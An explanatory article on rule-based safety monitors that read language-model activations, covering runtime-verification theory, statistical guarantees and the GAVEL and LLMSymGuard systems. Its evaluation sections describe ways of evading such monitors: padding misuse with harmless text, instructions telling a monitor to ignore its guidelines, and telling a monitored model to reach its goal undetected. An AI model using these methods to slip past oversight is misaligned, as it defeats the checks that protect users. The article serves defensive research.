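# What formal guarantees survive when safety monitors reason over unreliable internal features

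## What is a rule-based monitor on a model's activations, and what could it guarantee?

A rule-based activation monitor is a safety program that runs alongside a large language model. It reads the model's internal numbers, called activations, while the model writes, converts them into yes-or-no statements such as "the model is telling the user to click a link", and raises an alarm when those statements satisfy a logical rule. Its designers want it to catch misuse that careful wording can hide, using rules that a person can read, audit and change.

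A rule-based monitor applies exact logic to statements that a small classifier guesses from the model's activations, and those guesses are often wrong. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science that checks running systems against logical specifications, has a mature theory of what a monitor can prove about a system and a newer theory of what it can prove from noisy observations. How much of either theory applies to a language model depends on how the classifier errs and what kind of guarantee is wanted.

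### From a token to an alarm

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For every token, each layer of the model computes an activation, which is a vector of several thousand numbers. The activation depends on both the token and its context, so it can carry information that the word alone lacks.

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based monitor. One of its rules covers phishing, which is writing messages that lure people into giving up information or clicking harmful links. For each token, GAVEL joins the attention outputs from consecutive middle-to-late layers into one long vector. Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to recognise a property from activations, takes these vectors as input. Many probes are just weighted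 sums, but GAVEL's is a small recurrent network that processes five tokens at a time. It gives each of 23 concepts a score between 0 and 1. The scores need not add up to 1, since one token may involve several concepts.

A threshold turns each score into a feature predicate, a statement that is either true or false. The developers set thresholds on a calibration set, a collection of labelled cases that they keep apart from the training data. Thresholding throws information away: with a cut-off of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "true". (Some temporal logics keep the margin, as a robustness value whose sign gives a formula's truth and whose size gives the room to spare.)

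Besides probes, feature predicates can come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a few active units out of many, in the hope that each unit stands for one concept. The SAEs in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) have about 16,000 units, of which about 20 are active on a typical token. Comparing one unit with a threshold gives a predicate, just as with a probe score. A probe's developer chooses the concept beforehand, whereas an SAE learns its own units, and Rozenfeld and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees these will include the concept a safety policy needs. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a similar predicate in robotics, which is true when a neural network's encoding of the current camera image is close enough to the encodings of some target images.

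The rule is a logical formula over feature predicates. GAVEL's phishing rule is

c8 ∧ (c2 ∨ c6 ∨ c20),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Here c8 is "Create Content", c2 is "Click/Enter" (telling the user to click something), c6 is "Provide/Give" (telling the user to supply information) and c20 is "Personal Information". The concepts do not have to coincide on one token. GAVEL keeps a record of which ones have appeared within a window, usually the whole conversation so far, and applies the formula to that record.

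Suppose a user asks for a text message, and the model writes "Your parcel is on hold. Click the link". The scores below are made up, both thresholds are 0.5, and c6 and c20 stay low throughout.

| Token | Create Content (c8) | Click/Enter (c2) | Concepts on record | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parcel | 0.81 | 0.04 | c8 | false |
| hold | 0.77 | 0.09 | c8 | false |
| Click | 0.72 | 0.88 | c8, c2 | true: alarm |
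| link | 0.41 | 0.91 | c8, c2 | true |

The score for "Create Content" has dropped below its threshold on the last token, but the rule still holds because the concept appeared earlier in the window.

Two rates describe how well a monitor of this kind works. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of real violations that raise an alarm; the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that raise one. Both rates depend on the unit being counted, which for Rozenfeld and colleagues is the conversation. A conversation can easily run to hundreds of tokens, so a monitor that misfires on one harmless conversation in a thousand is much more usable than one that misfires on one harmless token in a thousand.

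### Checking a trace against a specification

Runtime verification checks a single execution of a system as it runs. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) contrasts it with model checking, which explores every behaviour of a system in advance and therefore needs a mathematical model of that system. Nobody has such a mathematical model of a large language model, so runtime verification is the natural approach. Researchers in the field have mostly monitored language models from the outside. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025), for example, treats them as opaque components whose outputs a monitor supervises. An activation monitor observes the network's internal activations instead.

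What the monitor receives is a trace, a sequence that lists, for each step, the propositions that are true at that step. In the phishing example the propositions are feature predicates and the trace begins {c8}, {c8}, {c8, c2}, {c2}. Specifications over traces are usually formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". Three of them matter most:

- "Always p" is true if p holds at the current step and at every later one. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, give the example "always stop at red lights".
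- "Eventually p" is true if p holds now or at some later step. A requirement that the customer pay every valid invoice in the end has this form, with no deadline.
- "p until q" is true if q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it.

A specification normally describes good behaviour, and the monitor raises an alarm when it is violated. GAVEL's rules describe bad behaviour, but they are easy to turn into specifications by negating them. With a window as long as the conversation, the phishing rule amounts to "eventually c8, and eventually (c2 or c6 or c20)", and the model should obey the negation of that formula.

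LTL formulas are true or false of infinite traces, but at runtime a monitor has only a finite beginning of the trace. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) therefore uses three verdicts. The verdict is *violated* if no possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, *satisfied* if every continuation does, and *undecided* otherwise. The paper's example is "not p until init", which means that nothing bad (p) may happen before a program calls its initialisation function. The formula is violated once p occurs before the call, and satisfied once the call occurs with no earlier p. Until one of these happens, the verdict is undecided.

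On the phishing trace, the specification is undecided at "parcel" and "hold", and violated at "Click". It can never be "satisfied" while the conversation could continue, because a finite trace can refute an "always" formula but not confirm it. The reverse is true of "eventually". A finite trace can confirm "p until q" and can sometimes refute it, but if p keeps holding and q never comes, the verdict stays undecided. Some formulas never get a verdict. Bollig's example is "always eventually p", since any finite trace has both a continuation that makes the formula true and one that makes it false.

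Bollig also proves that later observations cannot overturn a definite verdict, because the verdict already covers every continuation. This is a strength when the observations are correct, but with an unreliable probe, a single misread token can leave the monitor with a wrong verdict for the rest of the conversation. Alamdari and colleagues call their own monitor "overly zealous" for this reason, and provide a variant that resets after each violation.

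### The assumption that activations break

All of this assumes that the monitor has complete and error-free access to the trace. In *Uncertainty in runtime verification*, a survey of the exceptions, Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023) report that most approaches make this assumption. Bollig's list of the classical assumptions starts with a single observer whose observation is complete.

One consequence is that a standard monitor treats a proposition missing from the trace as false. Ferrando and Malvone (2024) show this in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, using a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. One property to check is that the rover inspects a barrel, finds no cut in it and moves on to the next. The trace shows barrel 1, no report of a cut, then barrel 2, and the monitor returns "satisfied". It would return the same verdict if the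 camera had missed a cut, because the trace would be identical. A feature predicate has the same defect, since a score below the threshold enters the trace as "false" whether the concept was absent or the probe missed it.

The third verdict, "undecided", applies only when the outcome depends on steps that haven't happened yet, so it can't be used to express doubt about a step that has already passed.

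A few recent papers relax the premise. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) covers four kinds of damage to a trace: a step disappears, two neighbouring steps swap places, a step repeats, or a step's contents change. The last, called corruption, most closely matches a probe error. For example, the model's third step should enter the trace as {c8, c2} but appears as {c8}.

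Whether the monitor evaluated the rule correctly on the predicates it received is a separate question from whether those predicates describe what the model is doing. Alamdari and colleagues' main theorem addresses only the first. It shows that their monitor is sound, meaning that after a verdict of "violated" no continuation can satisfy the formula, and after "satisfied" none can violate it. The theorem holds only "given a perfect labeling function", a component that assigns every relevant proposition and never assigns a wrong one, so it assumes that the predicates are accurate.

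If the two high "Click/Enter" scores in the table were 0.46 and 0.47 instead, the rule would stay false and the phishing message would go out. The monitor would still have evaluated the rule correctly, so no proof about the logic would prevent this failure.

A rule can also misstate the policy it stands for, and even perfect probes would not reveal that error. In GAVEL, the readable version of the phishing rule lists an instruction to "grant" something where the formula has c6, but the vocabulary defines c6 as the instruction to provide information and c5 as granting access.

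### Kinds of guarantee

The word "guarantee" covers at least three different promises in this area. They differ in what is random and what is fixed.

*Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) studies formula progression, in which the monitor rewrites its formula after every step into what the remaining trace still has to satisfy. For example, "eventually c8, and eventually (c2 or c6 or c20)" becomes "eventually (c2 or c6 or c20)" after "parcel", and "true" after "Click". The paper proves that progression gives the right three-valued verdicts on finite traces, and the proof has been checked in the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant. The guarantee involves no probability. The formula and the algorithm are fixed, and the result holds for any finite trace, including one designed by an attacker, but it covers only the predicates in the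 trace.

**True with a stated probability for a new case.** Let R be a monitor's score on a harmless conversation, and let the monitor raise an alarm when R exceeds a threshold C. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, computes C from the scores R₁, …, R_K of K harmless calibration conversations so that a new one, with score R₀, satisfies

P( R₀ ≤ C(R₁, …, R_K) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This probability is over random draws of the calibration set and the new conversation, with the model, the probe, the rule and the recipe for C held fixed. The bound assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution.

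The coverage guarantee accounts for randomness in the calibration set, so the stated coverage might not hold for one particular set, as *TRAQ* (2023) notes. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), on robot navigation, explains that a new calibration set would have to be collected for each new case for the guarantee to apply anew each time.

**True with high confidence over the draw of the calibration set.** A company that deploys a monitor collects calibration data once and then lives with the threshold. The version that fits this situation, as *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents it, has one probability inside another:

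P_K( P( R₀ ≤ C̄(R₁, …, R_K) ) ≥ 1 − δ ) ≥ 1 − β.

C̄ is a more cautious threshold than C. The inner probability treats the calibration set as fixed and only the new conversation as random. The outer probability, P_K, is over random draws of the calibration set, and β is the chance of drawing a misleading one. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses this form because its controller relies on a single calibration set for as long as it runs.

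Suppose a thousand companies each draw their own calibration set, with δ = 5% and β = 10%. Under the single-probability guarantee, their false-alarm rates average at most 5%, so one company could have a rate of 9% and another 2%. Under the nested guarantee, we should expect at least 900 of the companies to have a rate of 5% or less. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) notes that the single-probability guarantee may reassure an individual user, who rarely meets more than one failure, but is less reassuring to the owner of a large fleet of vehicles, because the failures can be correlated. The operator of a language model with many users is in the same position as the fleet owner.

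### When a guarantee is vacuous

A guarantee is vacuous when it is true but excludes nothing of interest. Suppose a probe misfires on at most 0.2% of harmless tokens, and one misfire is enough to raise an alarm. If we assume nothing about how misfires cluster, we can safely bound the chance of a false alarm in a harmless conversation by adding up the chances for its tokens. For 50 tokens the sum is 10%, which a developer might accept. For 500 tokens the same probe gives 500 × 0.002 = 1, so the guarantee is only that the false-alarm rate per conversation is at most 100%, which is true of every monitor.

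A numerically strong bound can still be nearly useless if it covers only one kind of error. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* notes that a system that always issues a warning never misses a danger but has no practical use. Likewise, a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms but detects nothing. A bound on misses is therefore useful only alongside some limit on false alarms, and a bound on false alarms needs some evidence that the monitor detects dangers.

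## How do existing monitors apply rules to activations, and how well do they work?

In most monitors that read activations, a probe gives one score for a broad category such as "harmful request", and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of new research papers, describes activation probes as a practical and already deployed part of the safety systems around leading models. *AASE* (2026) covers the use of probes to detect harmful content, defend AI agents against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) and enforce company policy. GAVEL and LLMSymGuard instead combine many feature predicates in an explicit logical rule.

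Conditional activation steering (CAST), from 2024, is a forerunner of both. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse. CAST steers only if the activation points far enough along a direction that separates misuse from neutral text. Rozenfeld and colleagues see this as a coarse step towards programmable safeguards, because users can choose the response to a broad kind of misuse but cannot specify what counts as misuse.

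The researchers also tested CAST's condition as a detector, without the steering. It raised false alarms on 60% of harmless conversations on average, ranging from 4% in a racism category to 96% for e-commerce scams. For tax scams, a randomly chosen misuse conversation scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one only 8% of the time (an AUC of 0.08), while guessing would give 50%. The test may understate how well CAST works, since the researchers joined all the turns of a conversation into one string before scoring it.

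### How GAVEL learns its concepts

GAVEL borrows its approach from computer security, where tools such as Snort and YARA let defenders write detection rules as text and share them. According to SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026), the presentation of GAVEL at the security conference Black Hat USA 2026 also aimed for an open collection of concepts and rules.

Rozenfeld and colleagues call the 23 concepts "cognitive elements". Seven are directives to the user (buy, click, send money), three are tasks (create content, build trust, write a database query), six are behaviours (threaten, flatter, pose as a human) and seven are topics (taxation, payment tools, elections). GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short example sentences for each concept, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for "Threaten".

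Running the monitored model over these sentences gave weak signals, so the researchers told the model to think about the concept while revising the sentence, and recorded activations for the tokens it wrote in reply. Probes trained on these recordings classified concepts more accurately. But the model was explicitly told to think about a concept, such as threats, during recording, and it gets no such instruction in deployment.

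The researchers chose attention outputs because they worked better in their comparison than activations from another part of each layer. In Mistral-7B, the main test model, they used layers 13 to 26. Each layer contributes 4,096 numbers per token, so the probe receives about 57,000. The recurrent probe is small, with three layers of 256 units. It adds 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds the model needs per token, less than 1%.

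Each training sentence is labelled for exactly one concept, and the other 22 are treated as absent. This keeps the collection modular, since nobody has to write examples for every combination of concepts, but it also makes some labels wrong. For example, "You will regret this unless you pay me" is labelled as a threat but not as directing the user to send money, although it arguably does both. Even so, several concepts passed the probe's thresholds on the same token in 54% of the dialogues that the researchers analysed. Nobody labelled the tokens by hand, so it is unclear how many of these overlaps were real.

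Another developer can reuse the sentences and rules on a different model, because both are plain text. The probe doesn't transfer, so the developer has to record activations from the new model and train a new probe on them.

### From concepts to an alarm

GAVEL records concepts in a presence vector, which has a 1 for each concept that has appeared in the current window and a 0 for every other concept. When a rule over this vector becomes true, the monitor can stop the model, substitute a scripted reply or steer the activations. The evaluation tested only whether the monitor raised alarms correctly, not how well these responses worked.

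The table gives the nine rules in words and their results on Mistral-7B. The two false-alarm columns come from different parts of the paper, and their figures don't match.

| Misuse category | Rule | Detection rate | False alarms, main results | False alarms, GPT-4 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information) | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| SQL injection | write SQL query AND incorrect SQL | 89% | 0% | 0% |
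| Delusional thinking | conspiratorial AND (engage emotionally OR pose as human OR sycophantic) | 90% | 0% | 1% |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | create content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threaten OR hate speech) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Election propaganda | create content AND electoral politics | 99% | 2% | 1% |
| Racism | create content AND ethnoracial identity AND (threaten OR hate speech) | 99% | 0% | 2% |
| Tax scam | threaten AND taxation | 86% | 2% | 0% |
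| Romance scam | engage emotionally AND (any directive OR payment tools) AND (build trust OR pose as human) | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| E-commerce scam | personal information AND payment tools AND any directive | 90% | 0% | 4% |

None of the nine rules uses "not", so if the window covers the whole conversation, no later token can clear an alarm. The rules also ignore the order of events, so the concepts that satisfy a rule can come from unrelated parts of the conversation. For example, the phishing rule is satisfied if the model writes a poem in its second reply and asks for a delivery address in its ninth.

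GAVEL's election rule is broader than the policy behind it. The policy targets propaganda, but the rule also fits a neutral article on how to register to vote, because writing one involves both creating content and electoral politics. This breadth seems to cause false alarms. When GPT-4 judged the text using the definitions behind GAVEL's rules, it raised false alarms on 30% of the harmless election conversations. Without those definitions it raised none, though it also caught less propaganda (66% against 85%). GAVEL's own false alarm rate was only 1% or 2%, perhaps because its probes detect something narrower than the concepts they are named after. If so, the probes' errors are hiding an error in the rule, and a more accurate probe could make the monitor worse.

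GAVEL also has a graded version of a rule, for developers who want to adjust its sensitivity. For a rule that requires all the concepts in a set C, the score is the geometric mean of the concepts' scores P(c):

S = ( ∏ P(c) )^(1/|C|), with the product over every c in C.

In the parcel example, "Create Content" and "Click/Enter" score 0.72 and 0.88 at the word "Click", which gives a combined score of √(0.72 × 0.88) ≈ 0.80. At "hold" they score 0.77 and 0.09, which gives about 0.26, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.43. The combined score is therefore low when either concept is missing, as it should be for a rule that joins them with "and".

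The score isn't a probability of misuse, though. Even if 0.72 and 0.88 were accurate probabilities of independent events, the chance of both would be their product, 0.63. The definition also covers only "and", while six of the nine rules contain an "or", and it doesn't specify which token's score to use when two concepts peak at different points in the conversation.

### GAVEL's test results

For each category, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects, such as questions about the history of an ethnic group for the racism category. GPT-5 checked them. Each conversation has 7 to 18 exchanges. The researchers set thresholds using 50 of the misuse conversations and 20 verified dialogues per concept, which left 100 misuse conversations for testing. They chose the thresholds by weighing detection against false alarms and did not compute a bound on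 either.

The average detection rate was 94%, the average AUC was 0.99 and the false-alarm rate rounded to zero. Rozenfeld and colleagues argue in their conference slides that harmful behaviour emerges from combinations of smaller patterns, which a "harmful versus harmless" dataset is too coarse to capture. The most direct test is a comparison with a classifier that also reads attention outputs but learns each of the nine misuse categories as a whole. That classifier detected 91% of misuse, with false alarms on 7% of harmless conversations overall and 35% in the phishing category. Composing concepts therefore seems to help, but the classifier was trained on 9,000 misuse dialogues and no harmless ones, so adding harmless examples might close some of the gap.

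GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL on ordinary misuse conversations, detecting between 85% and 99% per category. When the researchers disguised the misuse by mixing in large amounts of harmless text, GPT-4's detection rate fell to between 0% and 55%, while GAVEL's stayed at 86% or above. This is largely because padding cannot remove a concept once the presence vector has recorded it. A second attack inserted instructions telling the monitor to ignore its guidelines, which could work on GPT-4 but not on a probe, because a probe doesn't follow instructions. A third attack, which told the monitored model that it was being watched and should reach its goal undetected, was harder for GAVEL. It still caught at least 95% of cases in eight categories, but its detection of tax scams fell from 86% to 71%, below GPT-4's 91%.

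GAVEL had its clearest advantage on a tenth kind of misuse, in which the model covertly promotes a medical service while pretending to give neutral advice. It detected 73% of 250 such conversations and raised one false alarm on 100 harmless ones, while GPT-4 detected 24% of the misuse. In another experiment, an automated tool wrote concepts and rules for three public datasets, and those rules detected between 76% and 98% of the harmful cases. GAVEL reports no false-alarm rates for that experiment, so it is hard to judge how useful those rules are.

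### False alarms on ordinary conversations

The same language model wrote both the misuse and all the harmless conversations in the nine categories. To test GAVEL on other text, the researchers ran it on 1,000 conversations from two existing collections. It raised false alarms on 8.8% of those from UltraChat, which are mostly requests for information and writing, and on 0.8% of those from DialogueSum, which are everyday dialogues.

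Oddly, ordinary conversations set off more alarms than conversations designed to be difficult. One likely reason is that four of the nine rules include "Create Content", and people often ask an assistant to write something. Another may be that all nine rules run at once in deployment and each can add false alarms, whereas the test for a single category may count only alarms from that category's rule.

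The difference between false-alarm rates of 0.8% and 8.8% matters a great deal when misuse is rare. If 10 of every 10,000 conversations are misuse and the monitor detects 94% of them, it catches about 9. At a rate of 0.8%, it also flags about 80 harmless conversations, so roughly one alarm in ten is real. At 8.8%, it flags about 880 harmless conversations, and only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

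The paper's figures for racism and e-commerce raise a different problem, because there are three sets of them:

| Where the figure appears | Racism | E-commerce scam |
|---|---|---|
| Main results | 0% | 0% |
| Comparison with GPT-4 | 2% | 4% |
| Comparison of activation sources | 9% | 14% |

The zeros are not misprints, because they fit the F1 score in the main results. F1 combines missed violations and false alarms in one number, and for e-commerce it is 0.94. Detecting 90 of 100 misuse conversations with no false alarms among 500 would give an F1 of about 0.95, while false alarms on 4% of the 500 would lower it to 0.86.

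Rozenfeld and colleagues do not explain the differences, but the detection rates suggest likely causes. In the comparison with GPT-4, all nine detection rates match the main results. New thresholds would probably have changed at least one of them, so the differences more likely come from using a different set of harmless conversations. In the comparison of activation sources, the detection rates also differ (94% against 86% for tax scams, for example), which suggests a separately trained probe or new thresholds. The description of that experiment also lists layers 13 to 27, one more layer than elsewhere.

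A probabilistic guarantee requires one fixed monitor and one population of conversations. GAVEL's e-commerce false-alarm rate goes from 0% to 14% under changes not recorded in the paper, so no single figure can serve as GAVEL's rate.

The paper recommends GAVEL as an extra layer "where explicit guarantees matter most", but it gives no theorem or bound. It does establish that the readable rule compiles to one definite formula, and that when an alarm goes off, an auditor can see which rule and which tokens caused it. Its error rates are measurements, some of which would support a modest statistical claim. For example, if a monitor raises no alarm on 500 randomly drawn harmless conversations, its true false-alarm rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. For GAVEL, such a claim would apply to conversations like those GPT-4.1 wrote for the test, and the result on UltraChat shows how little it would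 imply about others.

### LLMSymGuard: rules over sparse autoencoder units

*LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025; also listed as *ConceptGuard*) builds its predicates from a sparse autoencoder. It checks the user's prompt before the model answers, so its error rates are per prompt and not directly comparable with GAVEL's per-conversation rates.

The monitored model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, is small by current standards. The SAE reads the attention output of the model's first layer and encodes it as 8,192 units. Aswal and Hudelot trained the SAE on 1,500 harmful prompts from three public collections, then dropped every unit with an average activation of 0.005 or less, which left 473. They used GPT-4.1 to sort these into 339 "junk" and 134 "rich" units, based on the tokens that activated each one most strongly. For example, one junk unit responds to the word "here" in an opening that all the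 prompts share, while one rich unit responds to text about crime, police and evading capture.

Each rich unit has its own threshold. The researchers tried setting it at a high percentile of the unit's activations, at the unit's highest recorded activation, and at the mean plus a multiple γ of the standard deviation. The third method gave the best results for every rule that detected anything. All three methods use statistics from the training data, which contains only harmful prompts, so a threshold marks an activation that is unusually high *for a harmful prompt*. None of the methods controls how often harmless prompts exceed the threshold.

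The general form of a rule is a list of combinations of units, any one of which blocks the prompt. In GAVEL, a person can write such a combination by choosing concepts by name. That is difficult here, because every rich unit responded strongly to several categories of harm. The five rules that Aswal and Hudelot tested therefore treat all 134 units alike:

- *All-AND* blocks a prompt if every rich unit passes its threshold somewhere in it.
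- *Simple-OR* blocks if any rich unit passes its threshold on any token.
- *At-least-k* blocks if the number of rich units that pass their thresholds reaches k.
- *Token-Vote-p* blocks if at least p different units pass their thresholds on the same token.
- *Total-Fire-Threshold* adds up the firings of all units on all tokens and blocks if the total reaches K.

The tests used 250 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset, and 250 harmless ones that GPT-4.1 wrote. For comparison, the table includes the model's own refusals and Llama Guard 3, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

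| Safeguard | Setting | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusals | – | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | – | 39.2% | 0% |
| All-AND | 95th percentile | 0% | 0% |
| Simple-OR | γ = 3.5 | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At-least-k | k = 8, γ = 3.0 | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Token-Vote-p | p = 8, γ = 2.5 | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| Total-Fire-Threshold | K = 10, γ = 3.0 | 70.0% | 23.6% |

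A rule that requires every unit detects nothing, while Simple-OR, which accepts any unit, blocks almost everything. It blocked 232 harmful prompts (92.8%) and 228 harmless ones (91.2%), so it hardly separates the two groups. Both extremes result from the way errors build up across units and tokens.

The counting rules do separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The researchers judge each rule by the gap between the share of harmful prompts it blocks and the share of harmless prompts it blocks. Token-Vote-p has the largest gap, and it beats Total-Fire-Threshold on both rates. It blocks twice as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard 3, but it also blocks 54 of the 250 harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 3 blocks none. Few operators would accept a filter that rejects about one harmless request in five, though Aswal and Hudelot call their false-alarm rates competitively low.

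Even these numbers are probably optimistic. The researchers searched for the thresholds and cut-offs that gave the largest gap and describe no separate data for the search, so they seem to have chosen the settings in the table using the test prompts themselves. They also had GPT-4.1 rewrite prompts as disguised, indirect questions, as in jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). If it rewrote only the harmful prompts, the rules may partly be detecting the disguise.

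The formal notation is also ambiguous. The printed formulas for At-least-k and Total-Fire-Threshold are identical, and both add up every firing of every unit over all tokens, although At-least-k is presumably meant to count each unit once. Taken literally, the two rows in the table are the same rule with cut-offs of 8 and 10. Someone who reimplemented the system from the formulas might not reproduce the table, and auditing a rule by reading its formula is reliable only if the code matches the formula.

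Aswal and Hudelot criticise existing guardrails for lacking formal guarantees of robustness and describe their own defences as robust. But LLMSymGuard, like GAVEL, is exact only in what it computes from its predicates. The only evidence on whether blocked prompts were harmful is a single test on 500 prompts.

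## In what ways are the internal features unreliable?

Methods for monitoring through unreliable sensors usually start from a simple model. At every step t there is a true value xₜ, and the monitor receives a reading yₜ that may differ from it. For yes-or-no readings, two rates describe the errors:

α = P( yₜ = 1 | xₜ = 0 ) and β = P( yₜ = 0 | xₜ = 1 ).

Here α is the chance of reading "yes" when the truth is "no", and β is the chance of the opposite mistake. For readings on a scale, the model instead limits the error to |yₜ − xₜ| ≤ ε. It also assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that α, β and ε stay constant while the monitor runs.

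A thermometer in a water tank fits this model fairly well. The water has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it, and the data sheet gives an accuracy of, say, half a degree. Feature predicates fit less well, and they satisfy some of the model's assumptions better than others.

### Is there a true value?

Rozenfeld and colleagues define GAVEL's concepts as properties of single tokens but describe them by what whole sentences do. "Threaten", for example, covers intimidation through harm and legal or tax consequences. The sentence "If you file late, the tax office will charge a penalty" could count as a threat or as useful information. If it is a threat, it is unclear which token begins the threat.

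Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found this kind of disagreement even on a simpler question, whether a sentence is grammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a well-established collection of English sentences labeled for grammaticality, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement. When a detector disagrees with one of these labels, the label may be wrong. One SAE unit that responds to ungrammatical text did better than an ordinary probe on the sentences where the vote and the label differed, so scoring it against the original labels would understate its accuracy.

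An SAE unit is defined only by the network that computes it, so it can be wrong only relative to a name someone has given it. Which units an SAE learns also depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired up the units of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its weights pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder). Only 30% of units were shared for an SAE with 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller one on Pythia 160M. When they compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the units in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

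A unit that a rule refers to may therefore no longer exist after someone retrains the SAE. However, the instability depends on how the SAE is designed and trained. SAEs with an older activation function and sparsity penalty shared more units across training runs, longer training increased the overlap, and earlier work on smaller SAEs for GPT-2 found that over 90% of units were shared. A unit that appears in only one run can still be a good detector, as long as nobody replaces the SAE. Many of these units had clear explanations, although units that appeared in more runs were easier to explain on average.

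The limit |yₜ − xₜ| ≤ ε also requires a correct score to compare each reading with, and none exists because the scores are a by-product of training. Even if everyone agrees that the model is telling the user to click, there is no correct value for "Click/Enter" that a reading of 0.88 could be close to.

### Scores near the threshold

Some errors happen because a score falls just on the wrong side of its threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) addresses these errors by using two thresholds. Its probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if its score is above the upper one. If the score falls in between, a language model reads the prompt and classifies it.

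Sending 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. One would expect this if the probe makes most of its mistakes in the middle of its range and its extreme scores are usually right. Such errors are the easiest to manage because the score shows which readings are doubtful.

Retraining a probe can move a borderline case across the threshold. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained from different random starting points varied a lot, especially the non-linear ones, so they trained many and kept the one that did best on validation data.

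### Features that track something else

A score can be far above its threshold and still mislead if the feature responds to something other than the concept in its name. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tests was to pick out headlines published during the Obama administration. The best single SAE unit reached an AUC of 0.78 (guessing would give 0.5), but it responds to strings of numbers, often in mathematical notation. A feature can also detect a concept accurately but have the wrong name. An automatic labeller described one unit as "names of researchers and scientific authors", but the unit identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.99.

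GAVEL shows how much a probe's performance depends on where it reads. It compares a version of the probe trained on attention outputs with one trained on hidden states from inside the same layers. The hidden-state vectors were four times as long. All rates are per conversation.

| Conversations | Detection, hidden states | Detection, attention outputs | False alarms, hidden states | False alarms, attention outputs |
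|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism | 31% | 100% | 6% | 9% |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 95% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scam | 79% | 89% | 47% | 14% |
| SQL injection | 98% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| General harmless data | – | – | 20.4% | 1.0% |

The hidden-state version of the anti-LGBTQ rule worked well, but the hidden-state version of the racism rule missed more than two thirds of cases. The two rules differ only in the group concerned, so the "Ethnoracial Identity" predicate is probably the cause. This problem showed up only in a test on labelled conversations and could not have been found by reading the rule. Attention outputs averaged 95.5% detection, against 82.3% for hidden states, but hidden states did slightly better on SQL injection, so neither source is best for every concept.

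In LLMSymGuard, the mismatch between units and names affected all 134 "rich" units that the developers kept. For each unit, Aswal and Hudelot traced the ten tokens with the strongest activations back to their prompts and noted which categories of harm those prompts belonged to. Every unit was linked to several categories, and 131 were linked to "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". The researchers attributed the figure of 131 to skewed data, because that category had absorbed many of the original labels.

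None of these units could serve as a predicate for one category of harm. But the result is weaker evidence about SAEs in general, because Aswal and Hudelot trained theirs on 1.2 million tokens, while Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion for their SAEs on Pythia. Aswal and Hudelot's SAE also read only the first layer of a small model, where features tend to be simple. In addition, a unit can have one clear meaning and still appear in several categories. A unit for police and evading capture, for instance, is relevant to many crimes.

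Researchers adopted SAEs largely because the model's own neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Several publications challenged that view in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), also concludes that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

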